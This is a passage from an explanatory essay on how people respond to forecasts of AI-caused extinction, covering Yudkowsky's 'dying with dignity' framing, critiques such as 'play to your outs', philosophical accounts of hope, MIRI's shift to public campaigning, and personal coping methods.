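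Yudkowsky's main objection is that such a scheme would not be what saves the world, because the people who save it would have kept facing the facts. People also seldom stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact for the same reason, and the combined probability shrinks. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Schemes in an untested field also tend to do worse than they look. In Yudkowsky's view, one that seems 40% likely to work has essentially no chance, and desperate schemes take money and people away from realistic work. He offers no data for the drop from 40%, but the point about multiplying assumptions doesn't depend on it.

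The rule still allows a researcher to spend years on an idea she thinks has a 2% chance of success, as long as she keeps believing the chance is 2%. She will then keep looking for something better, which she might not do if she had persuaded herself the idea had to work.

Yudkowsky also argues that people who expect everyone to die shouldn't hide this to keep others calm, or exaggerate the hope to attract donors. If good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate with each other. He also advises against wailing in the streets, since it would make people associate the belief with those who can't control their emotions, and suggests that anyone who needs to break down do so in private or with a trusted friend. He admits that speaking plainly may drive some people to panic, but writes that he had tried for some time not to alarm anybody and it hadn't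 particularly worked.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule against breaking ordinary ethics out of desperation with the example of robbing a bank to give money to the poor. Some people count the help to the poor but leave out the likelihood of getting caught, the loss of trust and the damage to their cause. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who overlooks such effects should stop calculating and rely on an ordinary sense of right and wrong. For those who insist on calculating, he adds that a desperate act will almost certainly fail to save the world, so they would give up their ethics for nothing.

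Yudkowsky says that he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and that no such option exists. In the comments, one reader wanted to break ethical rules to improve the chance of survival by about one in 100,000. Another replied that people often misjudge whether effects this small are good or bad. This is a strong reply, because an act with a one in 100,000 chance of saving everybody and a one in 1,000 chance of wrecking a better plan could easily make survival less likely.

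Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that unlawful violence could not prevent a catastrophe, because a superintelligence built in any country would kill people in every country. A company would replace an executive who left, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its unused chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research would therefore delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of people. Yudkowsky concludes that only a worldwide ban could work, and that it would require law and treaties. He accepts that states might have to enforce a treaty by force, but he distinguishes force that people can foresee and avoid from an individual's attack.

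Yudkowsky adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police. Some readers doubted the statistics, since violent movements that win can rewrite history. Another reader, who had reviewed research on protests, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Regardless of these figures, Yudkowsky's argument about the industry requires only that other people and companies would continue the work, which is hard to dispute while so many firms are competing.

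The post is gentler about rest. Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, knowing he couldn't keep it up. He doesn't regret burning himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. He felt that he had already earned a lot of dignity, and that if he couldn't stop the world from ending, he could be kind to himself.

His reason for slowing down fits the table above, since the same effort raises the probability of survival far more at 50% than at 0.1%. It fits less well with dignity points, which count one bit of log odds the same at any starting probability. In effect, he uses log odds as a reason to keep going and probability as a reason to ease off. Using both is reasonable, but the points alone give no basis for deciding when to stop. A reader like Ivanov's Dmitry, who worked until he collapsed, could decide never to rest because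 there are always more points to earn.

### If the forecast is wrong

Yudkowsky expected to be wrong about many things, since nobody has built a superintelligence. In a difficult engineering project, most surprises are bad. A fundamental misunderstanding of rocketry, for example, usually makes a rocket explode early rather than fly perfectly on half the fuel. But a surprise sometimes makes a problem easier, and he argued that people who had followed his rules would be in the best position to use one.

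Dignity is supposed to improve the chance of survival as well as offer consolation, because each rule preserves something that could help. People who had kept their estimates honest would be more likely to notice that something had changed. If they had also told the truth in public, others would have a reason to believe them when they said so. Having avoided desperate schemes and crimes, they would still have money, skilled colleagues and a decent reputation. Someone who had staked everything on one imagined rescue might miss a different one. Yudkowsky still warns readers not to set their hearts on surviving.

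Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, suggested ways to prepare, such as building teams that are very good at running machine learning experiments, so that the capacity already exists if somebody finds a promising approach. Yudkowsky had earlier said he wanted trustworthy people who could run large experiments without publishing the results. He thought almost any hopeful scenario would require them. Preparations like these make sense because they would be useful after many kinds of good news.

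This is a good case for general readiness, but it doesn't prove that betting on a single idea is always a mistake. If the idea turned out to be right, a team that had worked on nothing else would be further ahead than one that had stayed flexible. As Yudkowsky would point out, any particular team is unlikely to have chosen the right idea. But the field could still benefit from several teams pursuing different long shots, provided each knows its odds.

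### What was a joke and what was meant

The confusion over whether the post was a joke was partly deliberate. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls it "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. In the post's last section, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke, and Yudkowsky cheerfully agrees that it is. He then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

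Bensinger explained the post in a comment that he first showed to Yudkowsky and Soares, who endorsed it. He thought that only the title and the final answer were jokes, and that the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's beliefs and of an attitude Yudkowsky had found motivating. Bensinger argued that neither thinking a catastrophe is likely nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy, so it made little sense for an organization to announce either as one.

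Bensinger also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or would require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Its leaders did think success was very unlikely, but its researchers' views varied. In a survey he had run about a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five replies may not represent the whole staff, but three of the five researchers gave humanity at least a 30% chance of survival. At 30%, one extra bit adds about 16 percentage points, so someone with that estimate hardly needs a special unit to feel that the work matters.

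Bensinger didn't recommend the attitude to everyone, and suggested that people try different ones and keep whichever works for them. Readers' reactions support his caution. One said that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. Another said it had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on the psychological strain of believing that humanity is doomed. Some thought that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up, and *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposed a more combative attitude for the same odds. In Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a winter gathering, the speaker hates the framing but admits that the phrase has "a way of clearing the mind". These few reactions don't show whether the post motivated more people than it discouraged.

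### Objections to the measure

One objection to log odds is that they draw attention away from the less hopeless cases, where effort can raise the chance of survival more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is grim, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that it is much better, with a 50% chance of survival. Project A would add one bit of log odds in the grim case and nothing in the better one. Project B would add one bit only in the better case. On average, A adds 0.9 bits and B adds 0.1, so A looks nine times as good. But A raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, while B raises it by about 1.67, nearly nineteen times as much.

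The mistake is averaging the bits. If the person first works out the overall chance of survival, which is about 5.1%, and then converts it to log odds, A earns about 0.03 bits and B about 0.43. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so used this way they always rank projects in the same order as probability. Yudkowsky defined dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival, which is most naturally read as the overall figure. The objection therefore shows how people could misuse the unit, but it isn't a reason to reject the definition.

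Another commenter pointed out that averaging log odds can favor the option with the lower chance of survival. A gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But averaging the log odds makes the gamble equivalent to only about 0.32%, so somebody trying to maximize their average score would turn it down. They might even avoid learning facts that could move the odds sharply either way, which Yudkowsky would strongly oppose.

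A reply in the same discussion compared the measure to sensible betting. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because he has a 49% chance of losing it all. He does better by staking a fraction each time. Similarly, people who are far from success can look for improvements that build on one another, and return to plain probabilities once the odds are no longer tiny. This is a sensible way to keep score in the short term, but it assumes further opportunities. Someone who expects only one chance to prevent a catastrophe should choose the action that makes survival most likely.

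The other objection is that dignity means nothing if nobody survives to see it. One commenter wrote that dignity exists only in human minds, and that only outcomes count, not effort. Another reader replied that the post equates dignity with reducing the risk of extinction. So someone who cares only about survival has the same reason to earn dignity points as someone who cares about dying well.

That settles what to do, but it doesn't fully explain why dignity should be a comfort. Yudkowsky also writes that a serious effort would be "a better look on our tombstone", but after an extinction nobody would be left to read it. Any value dignity has beyond improving the chance of survival must therefore be for people alive before the end. A researcher who refuses to mislead a donor can still be glad of it the next day, whatever happens ten years later. Yudkowsky wrote more about such choices in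 a 2025 essay on staying sane. But people who think their actions matter only through their effect on the future will find little comfort in dignity.

### From dignity to public campaigns

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that getting people to listen was not the main problem. The commenter who thought dignity existed only in human minds also proposed widespread propaganda and international coordination to halt the supply of computer chips. Yudkowsky asked whether the world would survive even if these measures gave it three or six more years. Within a year, he was trying to persuade the public himself.

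MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) traces the new outreach to Eliezer Yudkowsky's early 2023 article for TIME. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Explaining the change of strategy later, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said he still thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough. But governments seemed more likely to act, because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and it expected policy and communications to take priority over research.

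In 2022 Yudkowsky thought it nearly certain that someone would build superintelligence and that it would then kill everyone, which left little to work on except putting up a better fight before losing. MIRI still thinks superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, but it now campaigns to stop anyone from building it. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky describes a draft treaty that would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. The treaty goes some way toward what the commenter proposed, but through law and without the propaganda.

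The campaign has grown since. MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and reported that it was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain had put forward bills to ban superintelligent AI. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign and planned to show a film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York. Its website, *Do not accept*, repeats the line "You don't have to accept this" and lists the risks that AI companies are imposing on the public.

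In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. It doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill people, so its emotional appeal mostly convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already thought. Leaving out an argument is not lying, so the film doesn't break Yudkowsky's rule on honesty. But Yudkowsky also wanted people to understand the danger, and viewers who never visit the website may not understand it.

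Yudkowsky's tone has changed more than his forecast, and he evidently started campaigning without believing the odds were good. A year after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026). Yet Kraus describes Yudkowsky's pessimism as stable since 2022, and notes that he once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

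The turn to campaigning partly supports Yudkowsky's advice about surprises. ChatGPT brought an audience he had not expected, and MIRI could address it at once because it had been making the same case in public for two decades. But the surprise also exposed a drawback of the 2022 post, because anyone who fully accepted its forecast would have given up on governments and the public only months before both began to pay attention. Yudkowsky warned at length against treating a small chance as a large one but said much less about treating it as zero, which can also lead people to abandon a plan too early.

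## Aiming to win against the odds

In the most prominent comment under Yudkowsky's 2022 post, a LessWrong user called AI_WAIFU used an obscenity to reject his advice that people aim to help humanity die with dignity. AI_WAIFU wrote that adopting this goal would be "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level, however bad the odds were. People who share this reaction keep survival as their goal, even if they accept much of Yudkowsky's forecast.

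### The case for keeping survival as the goal

AI_WAIFU's main reason was that people work hardest for things they want, and AI_WAIFU wanted a "catgirl volcano lair", a joking name for a fantastical future, far more than dignity. If humanity survived, AI_WAIFU also didn't want to remember having aimed for anything less. AI_WAIFU predicted that Yudkowsky's attitude would spread gloom without producing useful work, and intended instead to think carefully, make a plan, put on rousing anime music and get started.

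The strongest part of this case is that bad odds are a reason to change a plan, but not to stop wanting everyone to live. One reader defended AI_WAIFU by arguing that the difficulty of a problem can't make it a mistake to care about solving it. Aiming for dignity as a substitute for survival can also mislead people. Yudkowsky defined dignity by its effect on the odds of survival, but someone who follows the ordinary meaning of the word might choose work that looks serious over work that is more likely to help.

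Another commenter replied with a story about a person who decides early in life to build a time machine. The benefits would be so large that he can't bear to consider giving up, so his plans get crazier as the evidence against them grows. He might have done better to lower his ambitions and invent a flying car. The story is a good warning about impossible goals. It applies less to people who think survival is unlikely but possible, particularly since most of their smaller ambitions also depend on humanity surviving. Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, liked both attitudes, but thought that people who think like AI_WAIFU can lose sight of reality and that people who aim for dignity can lose their motivation.

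John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, finds motivation in the difficulty of the problem. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice, lists his post *We Choose To Align AI* under "determination". Wentworth borrows the post's structure from John F. Kennedy's speech about going to the Moon. He writes that most people are frightened when they first think seriously about alignment, and despair when they compare the problem with their own abilities, but that someone who wants a challenge sees the same facts and concludes that "this problem is worthy". He compares this to looking at a cliff with no clear way up and cracking one's knuckles.

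Wentworth thinks that wanting the challenge helps keep alignment researchers sane. This attitude doesn't require good odds, since a climber can enjoy a cliff he will probably fail to climb. But it suits only people who like such work and are able to do it, and offers little to a frightened parent who can't do technical research. As one reader pointed out, Kennedy's program also had an enormous budget because of the superpower rivalry. Wentworth labeled his post "poetry", so it is fairer to read it as describing a mood than as arguing about the odds, although he did say that aligning AI before 2030 was doable.

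### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, offered a calmer alternative in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win.

Suppose a player faces an opponent with 8 life left. Whatever she does, she will survive the opponent's next attack but not the one after, so she has this turn and one more. Her deck has 20 cards left, and only one, a spell that does 5 damage, could save her. She also has a creature that does 3 damage, and must decide how to use it this turn.

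- **Block.** She keeps the creature back for defense. It saves her some life but dies. If she then draws the spell, her opponent drops from 8 life to 3, and she still loses.
- **Attack.** The creature reduces her opponent to 5 life. If she then draws the spell, she wins.

Attacking wins 5% of the time and blocking never does. She should therefore attack, planning as if the spell will come while knowing there is a 95% chance that it won't. She can ignore the other 19 cards because she loses with them whatever she does. More generally, the chance of winning with a given action is

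P(win, given the action) = Σ P(*s*) × P(win, given the action and *s*)

where *s* stands for each situation that the player might be in. A situation in which every action has the same chance of success adds the same amount to each total, so it can't affect which action is best. This is why a player can sensibly plan for something unlikely without believing in it.

The reasoning works only if the player knows all her outs. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that her opponent will make a serious mistake, which would let her recover if she had saved some life by blocking. Blocking would then win 10% of the time, and attacking would still win 5%. If she overlooks the possible mistake, she will attack and halve her chances while believing that she is playing to her outs.

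Several commenters objected that card players can often work out exactly which cards would save them, but nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One suggested that anyone who adopts the phrase imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" until it sinks in. Another thought that if the advice amounted to learning more about the situation, people should say that instead.

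Ladish had already written that the world is much more complicated than a card game, and that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. His examples were searching for alignment methods, finding talented researchers and looking for policies that would allow more time. He admitted that he didn't know of any outs, and was working on things that an out might require.

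### A different strategy or a different mood

Ladish concedes that his strategy is "identical" to Yudkowsky's and says only the mindset differs. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives, and it makes him picture someone peaceful who has stopped fighting. By contrast, he pictures a card player as careful and engaged. He also finds it helpful to imagine a wonderful future, which Yudkowsky had warned readers not to set their hearts on. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that hearing "all your plans will fail" had hurt their motivation. Ladish didn't know how common this was, and was much more confident that his phrase suited him than that it would suit others.

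But a change of mood can also change what people work on. One commenter defended dignity as a practical guide, because people may be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to have no chance of success. The commenter also compared the most promising work to tidying a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are. A person looking for outs might neglect work like this, because it's hard to see how it would lead to victory.

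Another critic felt the phrase gave "the illusion of having a strategy-and-life-philosophy" without directing attention anywhere useful. If 100 people each played to their own outs, they could easily get in each other's way. Ladish answered that too few people were trying to make good plans at all, which he considered a bigger problem than bad plans. His answer may help someone who has given up, but it doesn't help when two people's outs conflict. For example, one person may want to slow down every AI company, while another wants to help the most careful company get ahead.

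People can also use the two attitudes at different times, which seems more sensible than choosing one for life. One commenter went through a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 and thought it was important, but didn't want to feel that way every hour at work.

### Long shots and false hope

Yudkowsky's rule against assuming something comforting and false seems to forbid the card player's reasoning. He wrote that even if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once. Ladish admits that his phrase might encourage such assumptions, but he distinguishes them from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several of these, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one while doubting that the others will go right.

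Suppose survival requires a reliable alignment method (10% likely), enough time to use it (10%) and companies willing to adopt it (20%). If these are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.2%. A researcher who doubles the chance of finding a method doubles the overall chance to 0.4%. That gives her a good reason to do the work without pretending that the time and the willing companies will appear.

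If she did pretend, she would think her work raised the chance of survival by 10 percentage points when it really raised it by 0.2. This wouldn't matter when she was choosing between two alignment methods, because she would overestimate both equally. But if someone offered her a job on an unrelated project that would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, she would turn it down, thinking it a tenth as valuable as her research when it was actually five times as valuable.

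Ladish's advice is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's rule, as long as people keep using their real estimates when they compare plans. This is psychologically difficult, because someone who plans every day for an unlikely success may gradually come to expect it.

### What counts as hope

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives what it calls the standard account of hope, that hoping for something means wanting it and believing it possible but not certain. Philosophers disagree about what else hope involves, but on nearly every version of this account, a person can hope for something however unlikely it is.

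But the standard account doesn't easily distinguish hope from despair. The philosopher Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients who join a trial of a drug with less than a 1% chance of curing them. They want a cure equally and agree about the odds. One keeps going because she hopes to be in the lucky 1%, while the other dwells on how slim the chance is. On the standard account both hope, so the account seems incomplete.

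Philip Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, suggests that the missing element is a way of acting. A person wants an outcome but has so little confidence in it that she may lose heart. To keep going, she acts as if the outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening, and she sticks to this assumption when the evidence changes so that her effort stays steady. Pettit compares her to a homeowner who accepts a quote of $100,000 for building work and believes it, but may still plan to spend $110,000. A 10% chance discourages many people so much that they try less hard, which lowers it further. Pettit writes that hope lets them give success "the 10 percent chance it really has".

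Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because hopeful people can openly admit the real odds. But he accepts that they may ask others not to go through all the discouraging evidence with them. That may do little harm to a patient whose doctors keep track of the facts. It is riskier for an alignment researcher, who could spend years on a method that doesn't work, or recommend it to a company that then relies on it. A researcher could safely use Pettit's assumption to motivate herself, but not to decide whether an AI system is safe to release.

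Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually act as if their chances were better than they are. They accept the odds and consider them good enough to try. On her account, a hopeful person sees the possibility of success as permission to plan for it and imagine it, and treats wanting it as a reason to do so. Martin's account fits the card player better than Pettit's does, since the player attacks because of a 5% chance and doesn't need to act as if it were 50%. Some philosophers reply that people can also hope against their better judgment, which is hard to explain on Martin's account.

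Jonathan Lear's "radical hope" is the sense that something good will emerge, though we can't say what, even after every particular hope has failed. Lear developed the idea by studying the Crow, a Native American people whose traditional way of life had collapsed. Yudkowsky's advice to stay ready for a surprise that nobody can foresee is somewhat similar. But the Crow survived and could find new ways to live. Radical hope can help someone whose research program has failed, or who expects humans to live on without control of their future. It is much harder to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit.

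All of these accounts allow hope at very low odds, but they justify it differently. The standard account requires only that survival be possible. For Pettit, hope is rational when it prevents a damaging loss of heart, so low odds can make hope more useful. Martin thinks hope is rational as long as it serves the person's own rational ends, while Lear's kind of hope doesn't depend on the odds of any particular outcome. Moellendorf is stricter. He argues in *Hope and Reasons* that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons, and he is among the philosophers who think rational hope requires some degree of probability. Someone almost certain of extinction might fail this test without a plausible route to survival, which is another reason to look for outs.

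Catherine Rioux addresses a related worry, that nobody can seriously commit to a goal while expecting to fail. She argues that a serious decision to do something difficult can rest on hope and doesn't require believing that one will succeed. If she is right, a researcher with a P(doom) of 95% can devote her career to alignment without lying to herself. Whether hope makes people act is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in several fields, including climate change.

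### Reckless and violent plans

A slogan about winning at long odds could also encourage desperate acts. Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", so playing to one's outs doesn't justify them. He was frustrated at having to say this, and compared it to telling people to stand up to bullies and having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone.

One commenter thought the danger was more serious, because it is much easier to do great damage than to solve alignment. If the phrase led 999 people to raise the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points each, and one person to lower it by a full point, the overall effect would be slightly harmful. Ladish thought this was a legitimate concern but said that people inclined to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example isn't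 very reassuring, since the sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

In at least one case, prosecutors have produced evidence linking violence to fear of extinction from AI. They allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home early on 10 April 2026 and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (Fortune, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Officials say he was carrying a document that discussed the risk from AI and "our impending extinction" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). The document also allegedly contained an admission of an attempt to kill Altman and a call for others to join his movement (Local News Matters, 2026). San Francisco's district attorney announced charges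 including attempted murder and arson.

If the document is authentic, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive, but it may not be the whole explanation. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about Moreno-Gama's mental health emerged at a hearing in July. The case doesn't show that talk of winning is more dangerous than talk of dying with dignity, since a frightening forecast could drive someone to violence under either slogan.

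Other AI-related violence may have nothing to do with fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city council member who had backed a data center in his district. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the police had given no details of a suspect or motive. Some residents disliked the data center, and people can object to one without having any view about superintelligence.

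### Campaigning as a source of purpose

Campaigning lets people aim for survival without technical skill or violence. MIRI turned to campaigning as it became less hopeful about alignment research and more hopeful about an international agreement. In Ladish's terms, MIRI had found a possible out. Yudkowsky had given that out little weight two years earlier, which supports the commenters who warned that nobody knows all their outs.

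People can keep working for survival without finding the struggle exciting or seeing themselves as heroes in the way AI_WAIFU did. Yudkowsky had been campaigning publicly for more than two years when he published *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* in 2025. In it, he wrote that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he usually credits "a great distaste for drama" and remembering that it isn't about him. He doubted that this answer would help anyone else.

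Campaigns also give people company, which may help sustain their hope. Pettit argues that members of a group often can't be sure that others will do their part or that their joint effort will work, so they openly agree to act as if both were true. Groups fall apart when members return to their private doubts, or suspect that everyone else has. A campaign also partly answers the worry about 100 people playing to 100 different outs, because it asks all of them to play to the same one. But members who have agreed not to dwell on their doubts may be slow to notice that the campaign is failing.

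Some respondents to Greenberg's survey felt less anxious once they began concrete work, and campaigning might have the same effect. But less anxious people may also find it easier to start, and some forms of campaigning require serious personal sacrifice. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail after locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She said she was "sounding the alarm" about the heads of AI companies, and urged them to regain their humanity. She can sound the alarm whether or not they listen, so her purpose doesn't depend entirely on winning.

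## Judging oneself by conduct and not by outcome

Some people who expect a catastrophe describe themselves as calm, though they have no plan they think will save anybody. Their calm doesn't depend on the odds, so a worse forecast shouldn't destroy it. They stay calm by different methods, though people often call them all "acceptance". One method is to change what counts as success, and another is to reject the idea that a bad forecast is a reason for a bad mood. An argument against one method may not apply to another.

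### Success as having done one's best

Duncan Sabien, a writer and former schoolteacher, thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. In *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), he explains why this doesn't leave him panicked or despondent. His answer draws on his frequent advice to children not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A girl who can't be content until her parents admit they treated her unfairly may wait forever, because they may never agree. Many children don't realize that they can choose a different condition, and once they do, they usually pick one they can meet.

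Sabien can control whether he tries to prevent extinction but not whether humanity survives, so he defines victory as having done the best he could with what he had. He also thinks of himself as someone who does his best rather than as "the guy who fixed everything", so a catastrophe wouldn't prove him wrong about who he is.

He supports this with a psychological theory that he admits is somewhat obscure. According to the theory, people feel okay only when they have a plan and expect it to succeed. Someone whose plan requires living another thirty years can no longer expect it to succeed when the forecast worsens. They may then become depressed, search frantically for a new plan or deceive themselves about the danger. A plan to do one's best can still succeed however bad the forecast becomes.

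Sabien also addresses the guilt that people feel when they imagine they could have worked harder, even if they couldn't have. He calls such imaginary choices "fabricated options". By "best" he means the best that a real person can manage, not what a superintelligence could do with the same body and resources. His view might help people like the respondent to Greenberg's survey who felt that no amount of work was enough.

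Sabien has grieved over the prospect of extinction and still considers it an enormous tragedy, but one that "can't quite cut at the core" of a person who judges himself this way. He adds that good things count even if they don't last. Girls in Afghanistan went to school for nearly twenty years before the Taliban returned, and those years still happened. That thought would comfort even someone who had made no effort, so it is a separate consolation from having done one's best.

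### Grief and the present moment

Gretta Duleba wrote a companion post, *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), in collaboration with Sabien. She helps people with relationship and sexual problems, and has three children. When she thinks directly about the possibility that her children's lives will be cut short, she can barely breathe.

Duleba sorts troubles into those she can control and those she can't, and puts most of the danger from AI in the second group. In her view, people who try to control it anyway make themselves anxious, and others become furious or depressed. By acceptance she means seeing how limited one's own role is and grieving over it, which she does in steps:

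1. She pictures the future she used to expect, including what she loved about it.
2. She reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction.
3. She pictures the future she now expects and notices the differences, a few of which may be a relief.
4. She lets the anger, fear and sadness build up and then subside.
5. She stretches, drinks some water, rests, and gets on with her life.

She repeats the process because one session is seldom enough for such a large loss. Between sessions, she tries to notice the present, since dread is mostly about the coming months and years, and even a bad year can include good hours. She also tells readers they may work on something unrelated to the danger. Her own work doesn't address AI, but she hopes it makes the world "just a little more worth saving".

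Someone with no talent for alignment research can follow this advice and enjoy an evening with friends without first deciding whether he has done enough. But following it takes practice, and it doesn't work for everyone. One reader agreed with a version of Duleba's argument but was "still not okay". The reader envied a wife who had apparently never heard of the forecast, resented the MIRI founders who had declared defeat, and was thinking of leaving LessWrong for good. Another reader thought that acceptance required no grief, and responded to the prospect of doom with a grand "whatever". But that reader didn't believe a catastrophe was inevitable, so had less to accept.

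### Whether a bad forecast calls for a bad mood

The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 post. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he grants that the expected future is "sad and horrible", then asks where he can find the "ideal-agency theorem" that requires him to be glum about it. He thinks people should stop imagining that they are living in a tragedy, and can instead assess the situation and do whatever makes the most sense and makes them strongest and happiest.

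Turner is right that no theorem requires people who expect a catastrophe to be gloomy. Theories of rational choice specify what an agent should do given its beliefs and goals, and theories of evidence specify how its beliefs should change, but neither specifies how the agent should feel. If two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, want the same things and choose the same work, one can be miserable and the other cheerful without either making a mistake in reasoning. This removes only a supposed duty to be gloomy, and knowing that gloom isn't required may not help a gloomy person stop feeling it.

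Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, also advises people not to tie their mood to the state of the world. A person whose mood tracked everything wrong with the world would feel grim almost every day, so she couldn't use her mood to judge whether the day's work was going well. Soares isn't recommending indifference, since in another passage in Scammell and DivineMango's collection he writes that people can despair only over something worth saving, and that they should use the world's failings as fuel.

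### Yudkowsky's three methods

Yudkowsky wrote his December 2025 essay on staying sane because Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked him to. He describes three methods and expects almost nobody to be able to copy them.

The first comes from writing fiction. Yudkowsky considers going mad as the world ends a cliché, so he won't write it or act it out. A hack author might make a character fall apart for dramatic effect, but falling apart does the character no good. He says he has thought this way since he was about nine, when he decided not to grow up like Raistlin Majere, a gifted and embittered wizard in a series of fantasy novels. He now refuses to play the tortured soul who sees the end coming, a part journalists offer him. He thinks nearly all the journalists who asked how he was coping before ChatGPT wanted that story. Some now ask because they are worried themselves.

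Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. He describes someone who was sure they were about to build human-level AI, met him, and then agonized over having almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes, because the person had found a new way to make the story about themselves. Even if the danger had been real, the danger would have been what mattered, not the guilt. As a teenager, Yudkowsky tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He worked out what he had done wrong and changed his approach, but he didn't make repentance the center of his life. Sabien's method gives people a secure way to judge themselves. Yudkowsky's is nearly the reverse, because he would rather think about himself less.

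The third method is to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky believes that something in his brain feels like a prediction of what he will do next but works as an instruction. When lying in bed, he can replace the image of staying there with an image of getting up, and a few seconds later he gets up. In the same way, a person who keeps telling herself that anyone in her position would break down may be instructing herself to do so. Yudkowsky therefore refuses to picture himself doing anything stupid or dramatic as the end approaches. He insists that this is planning and not self-deception, because when he pictures himself getting up, he doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to do it.

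Yudkowsky limits the claim in two ways. He thinks some suffering may be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove, which hurts whatever a person expects. He also recommends medication for people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry. His slogan, "Sanity is a skill issue", is therefore more about behavior than pain, and he means it as encouragement, since people can learn skills.

The evidence that the three methods work is mostly Yudkowsky's report about himself, although Arnold commented that it had helped him realize he could choose not to be melodramatic. One reader raised a difficulty that the methods don't address. People may not know what a sane response to the end of the world would be, because it is so unlike anything they have prepared for, especially if their sense of meaning came from leaving a mark on a world that would outlast them. Someone replied that "Stay still, die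 quietly" is a plan that at least beats going crazy. That may be true, but it gives people no reason to go on with their lives. Another reader suspected that contempt for journalists could be a way of dismissing what they had to say, which would be a failure of sanity very different from the clichéd kind.

### The Secular Solstice

*Feelings about the end of the world* points out that society offers no script for how to feel about the end of the world, and coming to terms with it is harder alone. The rationalist community has a ritual that partly fills this gap. Royster, in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, traces it to December 2011, when Arnold and 19 friends gathered in a New York apartment to try out a new holiday. By December 2025, the Bay Area event filled a theater with nearly 500 people, a band and a 28-person choir. The lights dim as the songs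 and speeches grow darker, then come up again toward the end.

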